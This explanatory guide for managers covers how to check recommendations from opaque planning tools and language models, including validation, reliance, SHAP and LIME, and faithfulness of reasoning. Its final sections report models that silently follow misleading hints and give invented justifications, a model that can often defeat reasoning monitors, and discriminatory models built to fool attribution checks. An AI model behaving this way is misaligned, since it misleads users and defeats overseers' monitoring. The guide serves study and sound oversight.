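# How non-specialist managers can check recommendations from opaque learned models

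## What the tools recommend and what a manager needs to know

A planning tool is a program that uses a company's records to recommend, for example, how many loaves to order, what price to charge or how many people to put on the Saturday shift. Many planning tools contain a learned model, a program whose makers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. A learned model is opaque when its user cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because the model is too complex, the seller keeps it secret, or both. The manager who has to act on the output often has no training in statistics or machine learning, and would understand little of the model's inner workings even with full access to them. Such a manager can still learn what the tool is meant to achieve, what records it uses, how its past recommendations turned out and how its output changes when an input changes.

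Food retail is a convenient example because shops place orders every day and see the results within the week. A hypothetical chain of 40 food shops has bought a planning tool for its perishable goods. Every night, for each perishable product in each shop, the tool forecasts the next day's demand, recommends an order quantity, and estimates the probability that the shop will run out before closing time. Shop managers see these figures in the morning and can change the order before it goes to the supplier.

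*Discounted Sales of Expiring Perishables* (Winkelmann, Elbracht and colleagues, 2026) analyses a large European grocer's daily forecasts, stock and sales for 1,705 chilled products in 676 stores. In one row of the data, a store held 12 units of a product, the forecast was 0.521 units, and two sold. The forecast is an average over many similar days, so one day's sales, whether two units or none, cannot show whether it was right.

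### The parts of a recommendation

A recommendation is an action the tool proposes, and it rests on a prediction, a goal and a set of constraints. Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, give the general form: from the set of permitted actions Z, choose the action z that makes the expected cost c(z; Y) as small as possible, given the information x available today. For a pot of yoghurt in one shop, Y is tomorrow's demand, which nobody knows yet. The information x might include recent sales, the day of the week and the weather forecast, and z is the number of pots to order. The set Z leaves out orders that would overfill the shelf or break the budget. The cost c puts a price on every pot that ends in the bin and every customer who leaves without one. (A tool that maximises profit works the same way with the sign reversed.)

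Any of these parts can be wrong while the others are right, and the order on the screen looks equally plausible in every case.

The tools rely on stock records, which can be wrong. *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded stock with counted stock for about 24,000 products across 11 stores of a British supermarket chain. Only 35.3% of the records matched the count, while 39.4% overstated the stock and 25.3% understated it. Overstated stock is the more insidious problem. If the record shows eight pots and the shelf is empty, the tool orders late or not at all, and nothing in the system shows that the product is out of stock. A better forecast would not correct the record. After a full count in one store, sales rose by about 11% over two months, and all of the gain came from products whose records had overstated the stock. That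 figure comes from one matched pair of small city-centre shops, so it is not a reliable basis for another chain's budget.

The prediction can be wrong even when the records are accurate. When a shop marks down yoghurt that is about to expire, some buyers would have paid full price and others buy it only because of the discount. As a rule of thumb, the grocer that Winkelmann and colleagues studied counted a fixed share of marked-down sales as ordinary demand. If that share is too high for a product, the forecast rises, the shop orders too much, the surplus is marked down, and the next forecast rises again. The researchers found that on days with marked-down sales, 92.2% of products sold more on average than predicted by a model fitted to the other days, and the size of the excess varied between products. Part of the excess arises because they counted a day as a markdown day only if at least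 one marked-down item sold. Markdown days therefore never have zero sales, which by itself raises the average for a product that sells less than one unit a day. The variation between products is still a reason to doubt that one share suits them all.

Even when the records and the forecast are both sound, the tool can go wrong in turning the forecast into an order. Bertsimas and Kallus simulated a firm with five warehouses supplying 12 locations and tested a policy that treated the forecast's best guess as certain. The policy's costs stayed above the achievable minimum however much data the forecast learned from, because the policy ignored how far demand might differ from the guess. In the yoghurt case, if demand averages ten pots, the right order could be eight or fourteen, depending on how much demand varies and on what a wasted pot costs compared with a missed sale.

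Many firms nonetheless forecast first and optimise afterwards, because, as *Bridging Deep Learning and Integer Linear Programming* (2026) notes, this arrangement is simple and cheap to set up. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) points out that developers train the forecast to reduce forecasting error rather than the firm's costs, so a better forecast does not guarantee a better decision. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, add that the link between forecast accuracy and inventory performance may often be weak, depending on the products, the ordering policy and the costs involved. A supplier who can show only a low forecasting error has therefore given evidence for the forecast, but not for the decision based on it.

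When a tool's goal is wrong, it is mostly because the goal leaves something out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 combinations of product and store in a supermarket chain whose system proposed orders to minimise cost. Store managers kept moving orders from busy days to quiet ones. The analysis suggests that they were making up for the system's failure to consider the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales that better-stocked shelves bring. The system may have correctly minimised the cost it was given, but that cost was incomplete, and the staff who unpacked the goods could tell.

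Constraints can be wrong because they are out of date. For example, somebody enters a shelf capacity when a shop opens, and nobody updates it when the shop later doubles its chilled section. The tool keeps capping every yoghurt order at the old limit, so the shop runs out every Saturday, even if the forecast is accurate and the costs are right.

### Three sources of opacity

How much of this a manager can find out depends on why the model is opaque. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity that people tend to group together as the "black box" problem. The owner may keep the system secret for commercial reasons, the user may lack the training to read it, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, including its makers.

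Suppliers will disclose some of what they keep secret if asked, most readily before the chain has signed the contract. A supplier may have good reason to withhold its code, but it has much less reason to withhold information that is more useful to a manager than the code: what cost the tool assigns to a wasted pot, which constraints apply, which records it uses, when the supplier's staff last refitted the model, and how the tool performed on past data.

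Lack of training also yields to asking, though the request has to be for a translation and not for a document. The supplier's analyst, or a colleague in finance, should be able to state the goal in a sentence that a shop manager can use. One way to tell whether the translation has worked is to ask the manager which way the order would move if waste became twice as expensive. (Down, or at any rate not up.)

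A modern forecasting model may combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of fitted numbers. Its developer can print out every one of them and still be unable to say, in terms a person can follow, why the figure for shop 12 was fourteen. A manager who asks for a reason will usually get a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. That account may not accurately describe how the model reached the figure.

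In most planning tools, this last kind of opacity affects only the prediction. People write the goal and the constraints, and can read them. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* describes some exceptions, methods that go straight from data to decision without a separate forecast. A chain that buys such a tool has one fewer intermediate figure to check against what happened, so it has to judge the orders directly.

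### Good enough for what, and for which decision

Validation means gathering evidence on whether a tool's recommendations are good enough for a stated use. The stated use is also central to the guidance that bank supervisors issue on models. The food chain might state the use as next-day orders of chilled products in its 40 existing shops, outside the Christmas weeks, and judge the tool by comparing waste and missed sales with those from the orders that managers place now. The managers' present orders are the baseline, the existing practice or simple rule that the tool must beat to be worth using. The chain can learn little from this evidence about how the tool would perform at Christmas or in a new shop in a seaside town. The evidence also doesn't justify using the tool's probability of running out to plan staffing, which is a different decision in which errors have different consequences.

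Even careful validation shows only whether a tool is good enough on average. A shop manager also has to decide whether to follow a particular recommendation. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, observe that much of the research on evaluating AI describes properties of whole models, such as accuracy or reliability. They treat the support for an individual recommendation as a separate matter.

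The two questions call for different checks. The chain can learn how well the tool does on average by comparing many past recommendations with what happened, or by running the tool in some shops and not in others. For a single order, the manager can check whether the recorded stock is on the shelf, and whether today differs from the days the model learned from, for example because the council has closed the road outside. What a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it also matter. A tool that has beaten the baseline for a year can still be badly wrong about the shop on the closed road. Conversely, one order that leaves twenty pots in the bin is poor evidence against the tool, because demand is uncertain and even the best possible order will sometimes turn out badly.

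In a second case, no check on the average is available. The same chain owns two brands, a budget range and a premium range, and has money to invest in one of them. Its commercial director describes both to a language model, a learned model that produces text, and asks which to choose. The model recommends one in fluent prose and gives reasons, but it gives no forecast that anyone could later compare with sales. The goal is whatever the director's wording implied, which could be profit next year or market share in five years, and the only constraints the director can be sure of are those in the request. The chain will make this choice once and will never see how the other brand would have done with the money.

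The director might ask the model how sure it is. Vardi and Sedoc gave seven language models 100 two-way choices with no easily checked right answer and asked for a confidence figure each time. One question was whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one. Two of the models reported 100% confidence, but both changed their answers when the researchers repeated the question, and again when they presented the same choice in a different form. Across the whole set, answers given with higher confidence did tend to be more stable, so the figure has some value, but it is a poor substitute for asking again to see whether the recommendation changes.

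### Reliance and trust

A tool that passes validation can still do harm if people use it badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people act on AI advice and collects definitions that are useful to managers. Over-reliance is following wrong recommendations, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. Appropriate reliance is telling right recommendations from wrong ones and acting accordingly, which is harder than habitually agreeing or disagreeing.

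When demand is uncertain, it is fair to judge whether a recommended order was wrong by what the shop could have known when it placed the order. An order can be the best one available on Monday night and still leave the shelf empty on Tuesday. A manager who accepted that order did not over-rely on the tool.

The experiments also differ in what they count as over-reliance. Suppose the tool recommends 20 pots, which is far too many, and the manager would have ordered 20 anyway. Ten of the 22 experiments compared only the advice and the final decision, a method that counts this case as over-reliance. Another ten counted only cases where the person's first judgement differed from the advice, which excludes this one because the advice changed nothing. The second method is more useful for a chain that wants to know how the tool affects its managers' decisions, but it requires managers to write down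 their own order before they see the tool's.

Companies more often ask staff whether they trust the system, but trust is an attitude and can differ from reliance, which is how people behave. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had online participants play the manager of a bread shop, ordering loaves each day with or without an algorithm's suggestion. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others. The second group followed the algorithm more often (in 48.3% of rounds, against 37.5%) but trusted it less (3.82 on a seven-point scale, against 4.82).

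The contrast is probably less stark than these averages suggest. The researchers asked about trust at the very end, after participants with varying demand had gradually come to follow the algorithm less. The paper's estimate of the trend implies that the gap in use had roughly closed by the last rounds with the tool. Following every suggestion would have raised participants' profits by about 27% where demand varied widely and about 3% where it was steady, yet participants trusted the tool less where demand varied. Low trust scores in a survey of the 40 shops could mislead head office in the same way, and high scores would be no more reassuring, since a manager can feel very confident in a tool simply because it tends to agree with him.

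Counting how often managers change the tool's orders also doesn't show whether the changes help. The store managers who shifted deliveries to quiet days were correcting for something the system's goal left out. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes supermarket staff who cut an automated system's proposed orders after a product had run out. The paper's explanation is that sales stop when the shelf is empty, so the sales figure understates what customers wanted and the proposed order looks too large. Those cuts hurt performance, but in a log of changed orders they would look much like the store managers' corrections.

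## What explanations of a numerical model can and cannot show

A planning tool may show a chart next to its forecast that attributes 30 pots to the promotion, 12 to Saturday and minus 4 to the rain. Such a chart is a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that splits a prediction into a numerical share for each input. Shop managers will want to use it for more than reassurance. If the promotion is cancelled on Friday, they need to know what the forecast would be without it, and the chart seems to show this.

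### How SHAP divides a forecast

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the popular attribution method SHAP in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between today's forecast and a reference forecast, which can be the forecast for one ordinary day or an average over many past days.

The calculation starts with every input at its reference value and switches the inputs to today's values one at a time, recording how far the forecast moves at each switch. The movement can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for the share of input j, which comes to

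φ(j) = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the forecast when the inputs in S have today's values and the rest have their reference values. (If the reference is a set of past days, the usual software fills in the rest from those days and averages the forecasts.) The difference in the formula is how much the forecast changes when j switches to today's value right after the inputs in S, and w(S) is the proportion of all orders in which that happens. The exclamation mark means multiplying together the whole numbers from 1 up to the given number, so 3! is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and 0! counts as 1.

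The shares always add up to the gap between today's forecast and the reference. That makes the chart look complete, but many different models can produce the same shares.

### Two models with one explanation

Suppose two models forecast demand for yoghurt from two inputs, whether there is a promotion and whether it is the weekend. Model A starts at 100 pots and adds 60 only if a promotion falls on a weekend. Model B also starts at 100, but adds 30 for a promotion and 30 for a weekend.

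| Day | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday, no promotion | 100 | 100 |
| Weekday, promotion | 100 | 130 |
| Weekend, no promotion | 100 | 130 |
| Weekend, promotion | 160 | 160 |

The explanation compares a promoted weekend with a reference, a weekday without a promotion. In Model B, the promotion adds 30 whether it is switched before or after the day. In Model A, it adds nothing if switched first and 60 if switched second, an average of 30. The same calculation gives 30 for the weekend in both models, so both charts show "promotion +30, weekend +30".

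Suppose head office cancels the promotion. Model A's forecast drops to 100 and Model B's to 130. A manager using either chart would probably subtract 30 from 160 and expect 130, which is correct for Model B but 30 pots too high for Model A. The 30 in SHAP's chart is a correctly calculated average across orders, but in Model A the promotion doesn't change the forecast by 30 in any of those orders.

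Other models would produce the same chart. If a model forecasts 100 for the reference day, 160 for the promoted weekend, and the same figure for a promotion alone as for a weekend alone, the chart attributes 30 to the promotion and 30 to the weekend, whatever that figure is. If it is 200, for example, the promotion's share is half of (200 − 100) plus half of (160 − 200), which is 50 − 20 = 30. The chart therefore puts no limit on what the model would forecast for the weekend without the promotion.

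An ordinary weekend would have been a better reference. Compared with that, the promotion gets 60 in Model A and 30 in Model B, which is what the manager wanted to know. But the promotion is the only input that differs between those two days, so it gets credit for the whole difference. The manager could get the same answer by running the tool again with the promotion switched off.

The ambiguity grows with the number of inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the SHAP values for one case give d equations, where d is the number of inputs, but the averages used to calculate them contain 2^d − 1 unknowns. A model with two inputs gives two equations for three unknowns, and one with 20 inputs gives 20 equations for 1,048,575 unknowns.

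### Local surrogates and counterfactuals

LIME, another common method, fits a local surrogate, a simple formula that imitates the model near one case. The software makes up many days similar to today and gets the model's forecast for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those forecasts, counting the most similar days most heavily. The weights on the inputs are the explanation. They can be read like slopes ("around today's values, each extra degree adds two pots"), but a manager can learn little from them about a day that differs much from today.

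A second run can give different weights because the software draws the invented days at random. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this on a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For the same 120 people, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP.

Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without changing the model. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in the SHAP value for age while their predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs barely changed. The test covers only one model and one data set, and the bands changed the explanations but also the ages the model received, by 6.4 years on average with three bands. Still, the result gives some reason to trust the order of the bars in a chart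 more than their lengths. A tool that receives temperature in broad bands could give it a noticeably different share from one that receives it in degrees.

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. It suits yes-or-no outputs, such as a warning that a product will run out. A manager might read, "With 14 pots in stock instead of nine, there would be no warning." Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if it is the nearest case with a different outcome, which guarantees that no smaller change would have made a difference. A weak counterfactual is any case with a different outcome. Practical software looks for a close case without proving that it is the closest, so managers get weak counterfactuals. In this example, managers can't tell from the explanation whether the warning would have stayed on at 12 pots, or whether it would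 come back at 20.

### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues asked when, in general, an explanation of a single case tells the recipient anything about the rest of the model. Their definition starts with what the recipient already knows, which is that the model belongs to some set F, such as the set of all decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs ("is it above 20 degrees?"), with a forecast at each possible end point, or leaf. Its depth is the largest number of questions on any path to a leaf.

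Seeing today's forecast narrows F to the models that would have given the same forecast, a set the paper calls F_predict. Seeing the explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the models that would have given both the same forecast and the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

where R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of models can fit pure noise. To compute it, pick n days at random, toss a coin to label each day +1 or −1, and find the model in the set that matches the labels best. R is the average quality of that match. If R stays the same after the explanation, the models that remain can fit noise on other days as well as before, and the recipient has learned nothing substantial about those days.

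An explanation can be accurate and still fail to show how a model reached its forecast. For example, "The forecast is 14 because the model's output is 14" is true, but it would be true of any model that output 14.

The test is also fairly easy to pass. If the manager knows that a model uses only promotion and weekend, the 30–30 split is informative because it rules out some models, such as one in which the promotion accounts for all 60 pots. But the manager still can't tell from the split what the model would forecast without the promotion. The researchers therefore treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

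SHAP fails even this test when the model could be any decision tree of unlimited depth. Today's SHAP values depend only on the model's average forecast and its forecasts for cases that share at least one exact input value with today. If the inputs vary continuously, as temperature does, a randomly chosen day will almost never share one. A deep enough tree can isolate each of those other days in a tiny region of input values and assign it any forecast, without changing today's forecast, today's SHAP values or the overall average. Today's SHAP values therefore can't rule out any pattern of forecasts for those days. This holds even if the supplier is honest and the software computes the SHAP values exactly.

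The proof assumes continuous inputs, but many of a shop's inputs, such as days of the week and promotions, take only a few values. The proof does not cover a tool that uses only such inputs. The same paper proves that SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a known grid.

A known limit on depth also restores the guarantee. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, or 64 at depth six. Once the tree has used all its leaves to match a large enough set of coin tosses, it can no longer adjust its average forecast, but the SHAP values fix what that average must be. Some patterns are therefore impossible, and the explanation rules them out.

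Suppliers can often state such a limit, but it may be less useful than it sounds. Many forecasting models add up the outputs of hundreds of shallow decision trees, and the sum of 100 trees of depth six can behave like a single tree of depth 600. The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation carries some information, not how much.

If a model adds up separate effects, one per input, SHAP recovers each input's contribution. But unless there is also a limit on how sharply each effect can change, knowing the effect of temperature at 21 degrees doesn't help predict its effect at 22.

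The supplier could disclose more with each explanation instead of restricting the model. A gradient measures how fast the forecast changes as each input changes slightly. Günther and colleagues prove that it becomes informative if the model's gradients have a known upper limit and the supplier certifies a range around today's inputs within which they change only slowly. The proof applies only to gradients, so a supplier can't cite it to support a SHAP chart. Strong counterfactuals are informative even for unrestricted trees, because they guarantee the outcome for a whole region around today's case. Weak counterfactuals are informative only with an extra assumption, such as a limit on the tree's depth.

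The researchers argue that it is reasonable to judge all these methods by what they reveal about the model away from today's inputs, because that is where they probe it. A manager who asks only why today's forecast is 160, and has no wish to reconstruct the model, could object to this standard. The objection has little force in planning, because managers usually ask "why" when something might change, as with the cancelled promotion, and the answer then depends on how the model behaves on different inputs.

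### Models that agree on the answer and differ on the reasons

Models A and B gave different forecasts with identical explanations. Models can also give the same answer with different explanations. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) fitted five kinds of model to 24 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. Four used decision trees and the fifth was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Thackshanaramana then compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs, using only the test cases on which all five models gave the same answer, an average of 68.3% of them.

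On 20 of the data sets, 76.8% of these pairs differed on at least one of the three top-ranked inputs, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. Tree models and logistic regression differed more often, at 87.6%. Both kinds of model rated some American defendants as high-risk, but the top-ranked input was prior convictions in one and age in the other.

The headline figure makes the disagreement sound greater than it is, because it counts a pair as different even if only the third and fourth inputs swap places. By a stricter measure, a rank correlation below 0.5 (where 1 means identical rankings), 35.4% of pairs disagreed. Two models also count as giving the same answer if they agree only on yes or no. One might have put the probability at 51% and the other at 99%, and different reasons would then be unsurprising. The study also used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for logistic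 regression, which could explain part of the gap between them. With LIME, which treated both kinds of model alike, the gap was in the same direction but much smaller (0.078 on the correlation scale, against 0.261 with SHAP).

The study's evidence of disagreement is stronger than its evidence for the cause. In a further experiment, pairs of the same tree model with different random seeds produced identical rankings, and the paper concludes that the type of model alone causes the differences. But the seed has no effect under that model's default settings, so the experiment probably compared each model with itself. None of the data sets involved forecasting a quantity, so the 76.8% figure is not an estimate for an ordering tool.

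Two charts can disagree in this way even if each describes its model accurately. If hot weather and school holidays tend to coincide, one model may rely on the temperature and another on the calendar, and both may forecast well. Each chart shows only how its own model produced the forecast, so a commercial director can't treat "promotion +30" as proof that promotions lead customers to buy 30 pots.

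Different explanation methods also disagree about the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. The paper advises checking first whether the methods explain the same output and use the same reference, since a difference in either can produce the disagreement. In Model A above, for example, the promotion is worth 30 against one reference and 60 against another.

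A chart that looks sensible is also weak evidence that it explains the model correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes reports of attribution and other methods producing plausible-looking explanations for neural networks with random settings, which had learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every explanation against an explicit alternative. A chain of food shops could do this by asking its supplier to refit the model to shuffled sales figures and produce the same kinds of chart. If shop managers can't tell which charts came from the real model, then those charts looking right isn't evidence for anything.

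### Models simple enough to read

The alternative is a model that needs no separate explanation. Anyone who reads the one-sentence description of Model A knows what it will forecast without the promotion. Cynthia Rudin made the case for such models in a widely cited 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation can't be entirely faithful to the original model, because a fully faithful one would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. Some explanations must therefore be wrong for some cases, and the user doesn't know which.

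A readable model can still be wrong. If demand follows Model A, Model B will over-order every weekend without a promotion. But a shop manager who has watched quiet weekends for years can object to Model B's "30 for a weekend", and the supplier's analyst can correct that line. A model made of several hundred trees has no single line that they could correct this way.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a firm loses by choosing a readable model. Defenders of post-hoc explanations say these let a firm keep its most accurate model, however complex. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns, where simple models often do about as well as complex ones if the inputs are carefully prepared.

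Thackshanaramana's study allows a rough comparison, though it was not about this question. Across its data sets, the most accurate tree model was right 82.7% of the time and logistic regression 79.2%. Logistic regression therefore gave 35 more wrong answers in every 1,000, and how much that matters depends on the consequences of each mistake.

The comparison is unfair to both sides. All the models ran on default settings, and nobody tried to improve the simple one. For example, a weighted sum of promotion and weekend can reproduce Model A only if an analyst adds "promotion at a weekend" as a third input, and the sum stays readable. But logistic regression can be hard to read too. One of the data sets had 856 inputs, and few managers could follow a sum with that many terms.

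Without settling the general dispute, a chain can ask the supplier to fit a readable model to the chain's own records and report waste and missed sales for both that model and the complex one. If the complex model saves only a little, the chain may reasonably prefer the readable one, whose calculations its staff can examine and dispute. A large saving would be a good reason to keep the complex model and rely on other checks.

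### Using attributions as leads

Attributions are still useful for deciding where to look. Suppose the forecast for yoghurt in shop 12 jumps from 100 pots to 450, and the chart attributes 340 of the extra 350 pots to temperature. The manager opens the weather record and finds 210 degrees, because somebody left out the decimal point in 21.0. The chart could help in this way even if it described the model incorrectly on every other day, because the manager could confirm the error in the weather record itself. If the chart had pointed to the wrong record, the manager would have lost a few minutes.

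Less published evidence supports this use than its popularity suggests. Günther and colleagues list debugging among the tasks where such explanations have proved difficult to apply. Short bars are therefore not enough for the manager in shop 12 to conclude that the other records are sound.

Analysts can treat an attribution as a hypothesis in the same way. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) compares twelve kinds of model that predict whether fragments of tumour protein will provoke an immune response. The models' SHAP rankings split into two groups that disagreed about which input mattered most. One model relied heavily on the gene a fragment came from, while another gave it no weight. The researchers removed the gene input and measured the effect, rather than choosing which ranking to believe.

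A chart is much better at raising suspicion about a model than at removing it. Suppose the chain uses a tool to choose which customers get discounts and wants to check that it doesn't disadvantage an ethnic group. A large bar for postcode would be a good reason to investigate, since postcode can stand in for ethnicity, but a small bar would not show that the tool is fair. Popoola and Sheppard state that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model treats groups fairly, and cite researchers who built discriminatory models whose SHAP and LIME explanations didn't reveal the discrimination. This is possible because both methods test the model on artificial cases, such as a January day at 30 degrees, and a model can be built to behave well on those cases but discriminate on real ones.

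### Research on internal mechanisms

Another line of research, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out what the parts inside a neural network do. For now, two leading groups have turned away from seeking a full account of how a model gets from input to output, which SHAP can't provide either. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, long pursued such an account. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that can have an effect within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

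Methods that partly explain a model are advancing faster. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model to turn another's internal activity into a written description, and a further model to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the original information. Training rewarded only the reconstruction, not the truth of the description, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already builds monitoring on tools that turn internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

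Not everyone accepts that full understanding is far off. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimates, from preliminary audits of one language model, that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but overstated in some ways, and sees no sign in it that interpretability will soon be solved.

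These studies concern language and image models. An ordering tool made of several hundred decision trees has no neurons to label.

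## Reasons that language models give for their own recommendations

The food chain's commercial director, who asked a language model to choose between a budget brand and a premium one, has no chart of inputs. The model recommends the premium brand and adds four paragraphs of reasons about margins, loyal customers and growth. These reasons are a post-hoc explanation, just as a SHAP chart is, although they read like a colleague's account of how he made a decision. A language model produces text one short piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the recommendation comes first, the model writes the reasons with "choose the premium brand" already in the text. Nothing in that process ensures that the reasons match whatever led to the choice.

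Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. An unfaithful reason can still be sound. Suppose the model recommended the premium brand because the director's request described it more warmly, but then justified the choice with a correct argument about margins. The director can use that argument on its merits, but can't assume that the model would have chosen the budget brand if the budget brand had better margins. If the request had described the budget brand more warmly, the model might have argued just as fluently for that one.

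### Reasoning text and the visible answer

Many recent models write a long passage of working, known as reasoning text or a chain of thought, before they answer. Some products display this text and others show a processed version. The answer can depend on the reasoning text because the text comes first, so it is more likely to be part of how the model decided than reasons written afterwards.

A language model's written reasoning is generated text, which Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, describes as a second channel and not a direct readout of the computation. Young cites experiments in which models reached correct answers even after researchers had disrupted their written reasoning. Young also cites experiments in which a model's internal activity showed that its answer was settled early, although it continued to write out reasoning.

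Young measured how often a model's reasoning and its visible answer differ about what influenced the answer. The study covered 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Young paired 498 multiple-choice questions from two academic tests with six kinds of misleading hints: a professor's opinion, an answer key obtained without authorisation, an earlier answer, a grading scheme, a tag in the question's data and a visual pattern. In 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words that would reveal the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

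| Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases. The share of cases in which models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning ranged from 19.6% for the model Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. This share also varied with the kind of hint. Models that followed an earlier answer mentioned it only in their reasoning in 72.2% of cases, while those that followed the professor mentioned this in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases.

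In one medical question, the hint pointed to the option that diabetic patients are less likely to get mineral deposits on a catheter. In its reasoning, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported a different option. In its visible answer, it still chose the hinted option and gave the explanation that diabetics pass more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form deposits. That explanation appears nowhere in the reasoning, but a reader without medical training would have had no reason to doubt it.

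Such invented arguments are the most worrying cases for a manager, but they were not the most common. In the models with the widest gap, the visible answer was usually a bare letter, such as "C", which leaves out the hint along with everything else. The 55.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often a four-paragraph rationale omits the real influence. It also excludes responses in which the model ignored the hint.

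Keyword matching adds error. It misses paraphrases such as "the person asking seems knowledgeable". It can also count words unrelated to the hint, since Young's list includes "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". Chance matches are more likely in reasoning thousands of words long than in a short answer, which would exaggerate the gap. About 6.5% of the responses also hit a length limit that may have cut off the answer, though Young estimates that this changes the overall figures by at most three percentage points.

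The measuring method can change the result considerably. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the reasoning text in 10,276 cases from the same research and found that it acknowledged the hint in 74.4%, 82.6% or 69.7% of cases, depending on the method. For hints from a professor, two of the methods gave 97.3% and 53.9%. The method with the higher figure mostly counts any mention of the professor, while the other counts only text that treats the professor's view as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. A supplier that advertises a high faithfulness score should therefore be able to explain what it counted as faithful.

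### What reasoning text is still good for

Some researchers argue that reasoning text can be informative without being fully faithful. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, attributes this view to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and considers it consistent with the study's data, since the reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.8% of cases and the answer mentioned it in only 32.8%. Young also cites a similar argument that the text can be useful for monitoring without exactly mirroring the computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that the monitor is looking for.

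According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google has built a live monitor for its Gemini 4 Argon model that reads an agent's actions and reasoning to block violations early. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the model can often defeat such monitoring when it has an incentive to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does.

The model's reasoning is worth reading, mainly because it may show that the commercial director's wording influenced the recommendation. If it includes a line such as "the user seems attached to the premium brand", the director has good reason to distrust the recommendation and ask again without revealing that preference. The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence that the wording had no effect.

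A model's stated reasons are an even weaker check if the model has access to the company's files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including several of the largest, on questions where the user had a known leaning, such as a county board's vote on whether to resettle refugees. They put evidence of the leaning either in the user's message or in material from a software tool, such as emails or notes. For answers that matched the leaning, they checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

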